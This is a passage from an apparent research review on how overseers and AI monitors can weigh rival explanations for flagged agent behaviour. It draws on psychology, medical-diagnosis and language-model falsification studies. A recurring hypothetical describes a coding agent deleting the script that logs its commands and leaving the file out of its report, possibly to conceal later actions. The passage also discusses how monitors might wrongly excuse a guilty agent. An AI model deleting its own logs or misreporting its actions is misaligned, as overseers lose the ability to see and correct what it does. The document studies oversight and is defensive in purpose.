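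The right answer from those records was 7, though, and neither the control group nor the students with two explanations reached it. The second explanation removed the bias the first had created but not the belief the students already held, presumably that firefighters need to take risks. This evidence suggests that an overseer who has not yet explained anything would gain little from the exercise. But many overseers start with an explanation, because a flag can arrive with the monitor's attached.

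In another study, 548 students read about a coming football match between two high schools and explained one or two possible results. Even those who explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing, made predictions close to the control group's, although the facts they remembered still favoured that team. This suggests that explaining a rival outcome can help even when a person's memory of the evidence remains one-sided. The result is not enough to conclude that explaining two versions of sabotage would make a monitor less sure of sabotage. A third study found that the effect depends on how plausible people find the alternative they explain, which seems more useful in practice.

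### Asking for too many alternatives

An overseer often reviews a transcript after learning that something went wrong. People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) link the bias to focusing on a single cause and neglecting other reasonable ones, and report that considering alternative causes can reduce it.

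Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), found that asking people to consider the opposite can make hindsight bias worse. They gave 79 students a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were not told who had won gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance on average. The others were told that one side had won, and had to say what chance they would have given it without knowing the outcome. Those who listed no alternatives first said 58%, which shows the usual hindsight bias. Those who first listed two ways the other side could have won said 54%, and those who had to list ten said 68%.

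The students who had to list ten managed fewer than nine on average and rated the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other possible outcomes. An earlier experiment with 56 students gave a similar result. Those who tried to list ten ways the losing side could have won gave that side a 24% chance of winning, compared with 45% among those who listed two. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

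Listing two alternatives did not clearly help either, since the drop from 58% to 54% could easily have been due to chance. These experiments therefore give evidence against asking for ten alternatives, but little evidence that asking for two helps.

There are also serious reasons to doubt the backfire itself. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another psychologist found odd statistical patterns in his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports the retraction of a paper on a closely related topic, subjective ease in judgments of the past. The 2002 paper has not been retracted, but Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine results of this kind from papers Sanna co-authored, including the 2002 paper, and found that all nine effects were larger than one standard deviation. Other researchers found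 much smaller effects. Schwarz replied there that the size of the effect should vary with the topic and the people tested, and that he had no reason to think the pattern would not replicate. He also said he had not been present when the experiments were run.

The evidence is mixed for the wider theory that people judge by how easily examples come to mind. In the original 1991 experiment, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which publication bias had inflated by up to a third. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that when a project repeated 12 experiments on a large national sample, only the ease-of-retrieval experiment failed. *Investigating the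 ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports another failure, with 661 people.

The number ten therefore deserves little weight. The first experiment by Koriat and colleagues offers a better clue. It set no quota but asked people for every reason they could find. They gave about three per question, and overconfidence fell by more than two thirds. It would be sensible to ask for the two or three most plausible rival causes, with permission to stop when no more come to mind. A quota is risky even if the backfire is not real, because people who run out of plausible causes will fill it with weak ones.

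The same effect may not occur in a language model. The proposed mechanism depends on the judge interpreting a feeling of difficulty, and there is no good reason to assume that a language model has such a feeling. A model asked for ten innocent explanations will usually write ten fluent ones. This could lead to the opposite error, in which the monitor excuses a guilty agent because excuses are so easy to produce.

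The text itself could still have a related effect. A monitor that has written two good alternatives and eight silly ones sees all ten when it gives its verdict, and the silly ones may make sabotage look more likely by comparison. An easy test would be to have one monitor write ten alternatives before giving a verdict and have another only read the same ten first. If both became more confident of sabotage, the cause would be the quality of the list and not the effort of making it. Researchers have so far given language models similar instructions mainly in simpler settings, such as a rule-guessing game.

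### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have built a whole procedure around the search for rival explanations. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) and called it analysis of competing hypotheses. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see things differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that are missing.
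3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
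7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the winner.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

In the nightly-job case, suppose an overseer has learned two more things. The developer was still using the deleted script, and a separate system log shows that the agent ran only ordinary commands afterwards. The matrix might look like this, with C for consistent and I for inconsistent:

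| Evidence | Sabotage | Requested cleanup | Cutting latency | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script is gone | C | C | C | C |
| The agent timed each step first | C | C | C | C |
| The final report does not name the file | C | I | I | I |
| The developer was still using the script | C | I | C | C |
| Only ordinary commands followed | I | C | C | C |
| Inconsistent items | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

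The overseer deletes the first two rows because they fit every explanation. Requested cleanup now has the most evidence against it, and the other three explanations are tied. The sixth step shows how much this result depends on the missing file name. If this agent never names files in its reports, the overseer has to delete that row too, which leaves one item against sabotage and none against latency or misreading.

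The exercise usefully leads the overseer to check the agent's older reports, but the matrix leaves out information. The timing of each step fits all four causes but fits latency best, and a plain C can't record that. The count also doesn't account for how common each cause is, and it produces a three-way tie between latency, sabotage and a misread instruction. Bayes' rule can be applied instead to the invented frequencies from the original case, with requested cleanup ruled out by the developer's statement. If one saboteur in four would have run only ordinary commands afterwards, and innocent agents always would, the probabilities are about 42% for latency, 38% for sabotage and 21% for a misread instruction.

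Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). One group had just been trained in the method and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Another group from the same cohort had no such training and worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The untrained analysts' probabilities were also more coherent, meaning they came closer to obeying rules such as adding up to 100%. Both groups were prone to the unpacking effects that support theory describes, so the method did not prevent the problem that listing rival hypotheses is supposed to prevent.

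Simple arithmetic did much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to fit the rules, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A company could do the same with the probabilities from several monitors at little cost.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not, and studied their written work. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Lehner and colleagues (2008) had found that it reduced this bias, but only among people without experience as analysts.

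Heuer never claimed that the method guarantees a correct answer. He said the matrix should reflect the analyst's thinking, not dictate the conclusion, and that one of the method's main benefits is a record colleagues can use to find where they disagree with the analyst. Defenders can also argue that the experiments gave individuals well-defined statistical puzzles, while real analysts work in teams on ambiguous reports.

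Karvetski and Mandel (2020) addressed part of this objection by giving participants evidence that varied in reliability and credibility. The 227 participants judged two hypotheses in each of six cases, and the judgments of those who used the method were no more coherent than the judgments of those who used none. Those who used the method also tended to weigh evidence by how well it fitted one hypothesis without properly considering how well it fitted the other, the mistake the matrix is meant to prevent.

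The defenders' stronger point is that the tasks supplied the hypotheses, so the experiments tested how people score a list of rivals and not whether the method helps them think of a cause they would have missed. The experiments also didn't test the benefit of a written record, which could matter a good deal to an overseer who has to explain to a colleague why an agent is still in service. For estimating the probability of sabotage, the evidence favours asking for numbers directly over counting the marks in a matrix. Doctors have to think of the right cause every day, and researchers can often check their answers against a diagnosis, although *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) calls the evidence for considering alternatives in clinical reasoning limited.

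## Doctors asked to list other diagnoses

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking the alternatives, and many researchers regard it as one of the main diagnostic mistakes doctors make. Much of the evidence comes from reviews of known errors. In one review, Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. According to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, mistakes in thinking contributed to about three quarters of those errors, and premature closure was the most common mistake.

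In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with bloody blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected a second explanation, a blood clot in the lung. Both explanations were wrong, and by morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, a far more dangerous infection that destroys tissue under the skin.

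Reviews like these are prone to hindsight bias because the reviewers know how each case ended. The two reviewers in Marx and colleagues' study at first disagreed about 48 of the 347 patients. They found an average of almost seven contributing factors per error, so thinking of the right disease earlier might not have been enough to prevent the error.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of premature closure as 58 medical students worked through 12 written cases. Some cases contained a distracting detail. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, a history of prostate cancer could lead students to think the cancer had come back. Students correctly diagnosed 27% of cases without a distracting detail, 17% when the detail came at the end and 11% when it came at the beginning. When it came at the beginning,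 they also read the case faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had made up their minds and were paying less attention to the rest.

The faster reading is weaker evidence than it looks, because students were told to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which encourages premature closure. A distracting detail at the end also led students to the matching wrong diagnosis almost as often as one at the beginning (30% of cases, compared with 33%), with no clear change in reading time. People can evidently be misled by such a detail even after reading the rest of the case with normal care.

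### Two alternatives, six or none

The obvious remedy for doctors who stop looking too early is to have them re-examine the case. In guided reflection, a doctor writes down a first diagnosis and lists the findings for and against it. The doctor then does the same for some alternatives, ranks all the diagnoses and gives a final answer. An overseer could compare possible causes of the script's deletion in almost the same way.

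*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested how many alternatives to ask for. The researchers gave 186 students four written cases based on real patients with appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. They randomly assigned 64 students to a control group that wrote down only the first diagnosis that came to mind, 58 to a guided-reflection table that asked for two alternatives, and 64 to a table that asked for six.

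| Alternatives asked for | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy could be chance, but they certainly don't point to a benefit.

The last column shows that students who reflected wrote down the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but they chose it in only about 40%. In roughly three cases out of ten, they listed the right diagnosis but rejected it, so thinking of it was clearly not the only difficulty. Some of the rise from 47% to 70% is automatic, since anyone who names three diseases has a better chance of including the right one.

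The students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 17% of cases. Of these 70 changes, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the revised diagnoses were more accurate than the original ones.

Lambe and colleagues also tested whether asking students for many alternatives would make them more confident in their first diagnosis, as in the laboratory experiments where the exercise backfired. Confidence hardly changed in either group, but this was a weak test because students asked for six alternatives gave only three on average.

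Several factors limit what can be concluded from the result. Lambe and colleagues point out that inexperienced students may already reason step by step, in which case the control group was probably reflecting too. The cases were also hard, and the group with six alternatives had no extra time to fill in the longer table.

### Trials in which reflection helped

Several other trials have found a benefit. Many of them are by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam, who use a version called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which doctors also list the absent findings they would expect to see if their diagnosis were right. In the nightly-job case, an overseer would have to ask what a saboteur would have done once the logging had stopped, and whether the agent did it.

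In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019), Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues showed 12 pictures of skin conditions to 61 final-year students in Brazil and gave them 30 seconds to name each one. For the next three and a half minutes, one group reflected on the diagnosis and on two alternatives, while the other looked for words in a puzzle. Final accuracy was 49.7% in the reflection group and 38.4% in the puzzle group.

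The 11-point gap overstates the effect of reflection. Costa Filho and colleagues assigned students by clinical rotation rather than at random, and the reflection group was already more accurate before it reflected (46.0% versus 40.5%). Its accuracy then rose by 3.8 points, while the puzzle group's fell by 2.1. The gain is still useful, since reflection took only a few minutes.

Reflection did not make the students better calibrated. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 15 points after reflection and 20 points after the puzzle, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six hardest pictures, both groups were overconfident by at least 35 points. Unlike the people Koriat and colleagues tested, these students became more accurate without becoming much better at judging when to trust themselves. An overseer who uses a stated probability to decide which flags to investigate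 would need both accuracy and calibration.

The benefit of deliberation seems to depend on experience. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamede's group in which conscious deliberation made residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases. Medical students did worse under the same conditions. In another of the group's experiments, reflection helped residents resist a diagnosis that came to mind only because they had recently seen a similar case.

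Vaguer advice has done poorly. Hartigan and colleagues list several trials in which telling doctors to slow down did not make them more accurate. Checklists about the doctor's own thinking have had mixed results. One with a mnemonic improved students' decisions in written cases, but a tool for spotting biases when reading heart traces had no overall effect. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised online trial of a tool meant to interrupt hasty decisions. *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that doctors who used the tool's mnemonic, SLOW, were no more accurate than those who did not. A monitor prompt such as "think carefully and avoid bias" resembles these interventions much more than it resembles deliberate reflection, which makes people go back to particular pieces of evidence.

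The reviews are more favorable to reflection than the 2018 experiment. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, identified guided reflection as one of the two most consistent methods. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth combined trials of reflection and found an average improvement of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, reviewed a wider range of tools. After excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, they found an average improvement of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29) across the remaining 26. They could not identify any factor that made the improvement larger.

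Scores in the 2018 experiment had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so an effect of 0.38 standard deviations is nine or ten points of accuracy and an effect of 0.20 is five. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly recruited enough students to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a five-point gain, although their results were in the opposite direction. The whole literature is probably best read as showing a small average benefit. But nearly all the cases in these trials involved a disease, whereas most of a monitor's flags may concern harmless behaviour, so the trials provide little evidence about how reflection would change the false alarm rate.

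### Diagnoses that people do not know

Doctors asked for other diagnoses can list only diseases they know about. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues argue that researchers can induce biases in an experiment but have not established how much those biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They say that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits. Mamede co-wrote the paper, so the dispute is partly about when reflection can work, not just whether it does.

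Graber's review appears to contradict this account, since it attributed only about 3% of the errors to a lack of knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, respond that gaps in knowledge can be mistaken for bad reasoning when errors are reviewed in hindsight. One error in the review was a diagnosis of sepsis in a patient whose high white-cell count was associated with a bone marrow disorder. A doctor might know about the disorder without knowing that it can look like sepsis, and would then have little reason to consider it.

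They tested the idea on 62 residents in Rotterdam, who took part in what they believed were three unrelated studies:

1. The residents judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in each of several cases. Some saw a case of inflammatory bowel disease, for example.
2. They diagnosed eight new cases. Four resembled diseases from the first part but were something else, such as coeliac disease.
3. They had two seconds to decide whether a given finding belonged to a given disease, for 24 findings per disease. Their score depended only on findings that separate diseases that look alike.

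In the four look-alike cases, residents with scores in the upper half wrongly gave a diagnosis from the first part 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for those in the lower half. In the other four cases, the two halves did not clearly differ. The two halves also had similar experience and took almost the same time, just under 80 seconds a case, so thinking for longer does not explain why the better-informed residents made fewer of these errors.

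This is good evidence that knowledge and resistance to bias are correlated. But Mamede and colleagues measured the residents' knowledge without varying it, so some other difference between the residents could explain both. The bias was also weak, since having just seen a similar disease did not clearly increase errors across all the residents. Both halves spent slightly more time on the look-alike cases, whereas Al Essa's misled students read faster, so reading time is an unreliable sign that someone has stopped thinking.

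The missing-knowledge account explains why reflection helped residents but not students in Mamede's experiment. It also fits the results with the skin pictures, where the reflection group's advantage was clearest on the six easier pictures, whose diagnoses students were more likely to know. On the harder pictures, the group's lead was smaller and could have been chance.

Missing knowledge less easily explains why some students wrote down the right diagnosis and then rejected it, since they knew the disease existed. They may not have known which findings distinguish it from the alternatives, but then the explanation works only if "missing knowledge" means much more than being unable to name the disease. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, judges that biases and knowledge gaps contribute about equally to diagnostic failure.

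An overseer can lack either kind of knowledge. Someone new to the field may not know that coding agents sometimes delete things to save time, and so would leave that cause off the list. Someone who knows this may still be unable to tell it from sabotage. The missing file name in the agent's report is a clue only to an overseer who knows how often innocent agents omit such names, and an instruction to consider alternatives does not supply such facts. A catalogue of past incidents, with the signs that revealed the cause of each, might help more than a blank box labelled "other explanations".

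### Suggestions from somebody else

A computer or a colleague can also supply the list. Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues developed a tool that shows family doctors a set of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation, based on the patient's main symptom, risk factors and basic details. Kourtidis and colleagues report that early suggestions made doctors more accurate in three studies, two with detailed online cases and one with actors as patients. Consultations did not become significantly longer, and doctors did not order significantly more tests. Another group, Sibbald and colleagues, found that early suggestions improved accuracy by getting doctors to consider more diagnoses.

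Kostopoulou and Kourtidis then ran three experiments to find out how the suggestions helped. In the first, doctors read a long list after typing their own diagnosis, and the list had no clear effect. In the second, 248 family doctors each diagnosed two cases and saw a list of 12 suggestions in one of them. They could then ask for more information, which the researchers had written to favour no diagnosis. When doctors had seen the list, they rated this information as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without the list).

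In the third experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues tested whether doctors had been taking the most likely diagnosis on the list as confirmation. They removed it and showed the rest of the list to new doctors. Of these doctors, 18.9% changed their minds, compared with 9.4% when the list had included that diagnosis. But doctors who saw no list had changed their minds in 18.0% of cases, so removing the diagnosis only undid the harm that the full list seemed to have caused. These figures count changes of mind, so they don't measure which doctors ended up more accurate.

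Two differences may explain why the idea worked in the earlier online studies but not in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues. Doctors in the online studies took part for three hours and asked about 19 questions per case, so they had more chance to follow up a suggestion. They also did not have to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty before seeing the suggestions. Kourtidis and colleagues think this early commitment may have made the doctors in their own experiments less willing to change their diagnosis. In all three experiments, doctors who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it.

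A single suggestion is closer to what an overseer gets from a monitor. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six referral letters from family doctors. Two letters contained a correct suggested diagnosis, two contained a plausible but wrong one, and two described only the complaint. After diagnosing all six patients, the interns went back and listed the other diagnoses they would consider.

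| Suggestion in the letter | Average number of alternatives | Accuracy score | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.46 | 6.2 |
| Correct | 1.52 | 0.57 | 6.2 |
| Incorrect | 1.42 | 0.51 | 6.4 |

Both right and wrong suggestions led interns to list fewer alternative diagnoses. The differences in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance, and a wrong suggestion did no visible harm, but with only 39 interns in the main analysis, the study could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. Still, interns who reached the correct diagnosis listed no more alternatives than those who got it wrong (1.5 against 1.6), which is a reason not to use the length of an overseer's list as a measure of quality.

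In one case the patient had a twisted ovary, a condition the interns probably knew less well than appendicitis. Without help, 2 of 12 interns diagnosed it, and 6 of 12 did when the letter suggested it. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that a suggestion helps most when doctors know less about the condition.

Pham and colleagues argue that an AI's verdict is a cue that crowds out other hypotheses, which would explain how a suggestion could shorten the list of other diagnoses without changing confidence. On this view, two reviewers can trust an AI equally but rely on it to different degrees, because only one has an alternative in mind. The usual remedy for overreliance, making people trust the system less, would do little for a reviewer who has nothing to compare its verdict with.

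Pham and colleagues predict that an explanation that only supports the AI's verdict will make that verdict easier to recall and lead people to look for confirming evidence. An explanation that includes a plausible alternative, and the evidence that would distinguish it from the verdict, should lead them to search more widely. A confidence figure alone might show how reliable the system is, but it does not give the reviewer another possible cause to check. The interns' shorter lists are consistent with these predictions but do not test them.

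Suppose a monitor flags the nightly job with the message "The agent deleted its command log to conceal later actions." The overseer then has a motive in mind before opening the transcript. A more useful flag would describe the deletion of the script that logs the agent's commands, list concealment and cutting latency as possible explanations, and refer the overseer to the agent's earlier reports to check whether it usually names the files it deletes. This flag would direct the overseer to the same deletion, but would also give them a way to find out if the monitor was wrong.

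Pham and colleagues advise forming a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, but committing early may make people stubborn. An overseer could first write down two or three possible causes, without choosing one or rating their confidence, and only then read the monitor's explanation. None of these studies tested that order. An overseer who reviews only flagged transcripts would also still know that the monitor suspects something. Mixing in some unflagged transcripts would make that less certain, but would add more reading.

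### A panel with a challenger

Some AI diagnosis systems assign one role to list possible diagnoses and another to challenge them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a program, called an orchestrator, that directs a language model to play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses with probabilities and updates it after each finding. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The other three choose tests, watch costs and check the panel's work for errors.

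The researchers turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the system starts with a short summary and must request any further information. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 79% of the cases correctly. With the panel, it diagnosed about 80% correctly and spent about 70% less on tests. A more expensive version reached 85.5%, but it combined the work of several panels, and pooling several attempts often improves accuracy by itself.

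For o3, the standard panel mostly saved money. Dr. Challenger may be part of the reason, since a test that could rule out the leading diagnosis is often more useful than another that supports it. But the savings could equally come from the role assigned to control costs. The published comparisons vary the model, the budget and the number of panels, but they do not remove one role at a time, so they don't show whether Dr. Challenger corrected wrong diagnoses more often than it led the panel to abandon right ones.

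## A rule-guessing game in which language models test their own guesses

Since 1960, psychologists have used a number puzzle to study whether people look for evidence that could disprove their own ideas. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fitted. They could announce a rule whenever they felt sure, and carry on if it was wrong. The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

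Only six people announced the correct rule on their first try, though 21 found it eventually. People tend to start with a narrower guess, such as even numbers going up by two, and then try sets like 8, 10, 12. These fit both the guess and the real rule, so the answer is always yes and the guess is never ruled out. Those who were right the first time had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

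In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the game to eight language models. Three played both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, so there were eleven set-ups. Each set-up played 80 games. In every game, the model saw one set of numbers that fitted the hidden rule, then in each of 45 rounds stated a guess and proposed a new set. It learned whether each set fitted, but not whether its guess was right. A game counted as solved if any guess matched the rule. This scoring is generous, because a model could state the right rule and later abandon it, whereas a monitor has to settle on a verdict.

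### One game, test by test

One of the study's sample games starts from 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model first guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. Under the ordinary instructions, it tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. It gets a yes both times and keeps its guess.

In another version of the game, the model makes the same first guess but tries 2, 4, 6, which doesn't fit the guess. If the guess were right, the answer would be no. The answer is yes, so the model switches to "all three numbers are even". It then tries 2, 4, 5, which doesn't fit the new guess, and the answer is no, as it would be if that guess were right.

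Jhaveri and colleagues built their games from groups of four rules that all fit the same starting numbers. The model never sees the group, but comparing its rules shows how much each test can reveal:

| Test | All even | Each number divides the next | Exactly two equal | At least one even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| 4, 6, 6 | fits | breaks | fits | fits |
| 2, 4, 6 | fits | breaks | breaks | fits |
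| 2, 4, 5 | breaks | breaks | breaks | fits |

The first test fits all four rules, so it is as uninformative as the missing script in the nightly-job case, which every explanation accounts for. The second eliminates one rule, but not the one the model guessed. The last two tests alone reduce the four rules to one.

### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with the puzzle. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example before each test and propose numbers that are opposite in that respect. If the new numbers still fit the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. The model has to propose a test and accept the result, whereas people in the consider-the-opposite experiments only had to write down reasons against their own answers.

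Dual-Goal gives the model two rules to find, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which are all the others. After each test, the feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. The information is the same, but a set that breaks the hidden rule is now an example of MED, which probably gives the model more reason to test such sets.

| Average share of games solved | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
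|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The study's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is the average for the two instructions in the set-ups with reasoning. Across all eleven set-ups, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 32% to 41%, and Dual-Goal raised it to 37%.

Dual-Goal lowered success in three of the five set-ups without reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B solved only one fewer game, but Qwen3-14B fell from 23% to 13% and Qwen3-32B from 33% to 10%. Qwen3-32B's first guess was right in all eight games it still solved, so 45 rounds of testing did not help it solve any others. Without reasoning, these models wrote only a short line per turn, and keeping track of two rules may have been too much for them. A monitor that has to answer immediately to keep costs down could have the same trouble with a complicated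 instruction.

Under the ordinary instructions, every set-up ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it. Set-ups with a higher ratio of contradicting to fitting tests tended to solve more games. But this ratio can't fully explain success, because switching on reasoning lowered it for all three Qwen3 models, yet they solved more games. Qwen3-32B's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, while the share of games it solved rose from 33% to 41%. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

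A smaller experiment separated thinking of possible rules from testing them. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed five guesses and four tests. The models solved between 69% and 79% of games under the ordinary instructions. Think-in-Opposites brought the weakest model up to 78% but made little or no difference to the other two, even though their ratio of contradicting tests doubled. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute this to the task being easier. It may also mean that much of the difficulty in the original game is in thinking of the right rule, and that a model with a good list of rival rules needs less prompting to test them.

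### Training the habit into a model

An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent. They recorded 1,600 games played under Think-in-Opposites, then trained models to propose the same tests when given only the ordinary instructions. The training games used different rules from the test games.

After training on its own games, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64%, about what the instruction had achieved. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own games, though that gain could just possibly be chance, and to 59% after training on the larger model's games. Part of the gain to 59% came from learning from a stronger model, since training on games the larger model had played under ordinary instructions raised the smaller one to 44%.

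The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children work out causes. A machine switches on when the right objects are on it, and the player has to find out which objects matter and how they combine. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, compared with 57% before training, although the training had involved only numbers. Giving the untrained model a Think-in-Opposites instruction written for the Blicket test worked better than training, raising its score to 86%. The small model barely improved when trained on its own games, going from 32% to 34%.

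In mathematics, only the small model clearly improved. The researchers told the models whenever an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. On problems from AIME 2025, a competition for school students, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60%, against 33% for the untrained version, and on a harder set it solved 40% against 30%. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. These totals include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't isolate the training's effect on correcting mistakes. A monitor would also seldom be told that its last verdict was wrong.

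### When a test that fits the guess is the right one

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a general strategy of testing cases that fit the guess, and that this strategy is often sensible. It fails in Wason's puzzle because the first guess is usually narrower than the rule. But when the guess is too broad, only tests that fit it can refute it. For example, if someone guesses "even numbers" and the rule is "even numbers in increasing order", then 8, 6, 4 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it.

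Jhaveri and colleagues accept the point but say they followed Wason's design because their hidden rules are generally broad. That is fair for "at least one odd number", but less so for "all cube numbers" or "all end with 1". Their results by type of rule give the objection some support. Dual-Goal raised success on rules about positive and negative signs in all six set-ups with reasoning, but in four of them it lowered success on rules about properties such as being prime or a cube, a group that includes the narrowest rules. Each comparison used at most 25 games per set-up.

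In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise the number game for not tracking whether each guess was too narrow or too broad. They built a version that uses words. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal", so its first guess is nearly always too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games each, and the best, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75%. Models did much better if a smaller share of their tests fitted their own guess (the correlation between that share and success was −0.78), as expected from Klayman and Ha's argument about guesses that are too narrow.

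Many failures also involved looking for the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about spelling, such as every word beginning with the same letter. Lost games run longer, which gives the model more chances to make an odd guess like this. Still, choosing better tests won't help much until the model thinks of a better category of rule.

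The objection is useful for a monitor or overseer that can run its own tests. Suppose an investigator can rerun the nightly job with different scripts in the folder, and suspects that the agent deletes scripts that record its actions. If the agent really deletes anything slow, every slow logging script will be deleted as predicted, and the investigator will grow more confident of a wrong explanation. A slow script that records nothing would expose the mistake. Now suppose the investigator believes the agent deletes anything slow, when it really deletes only logging scripts. The investigator would expect the same test script to be deleted, so its survival would refute the guess. The script works in both cases because the two explanations predict different results for it, which matters more than whether the investigator expects it to be deleted.

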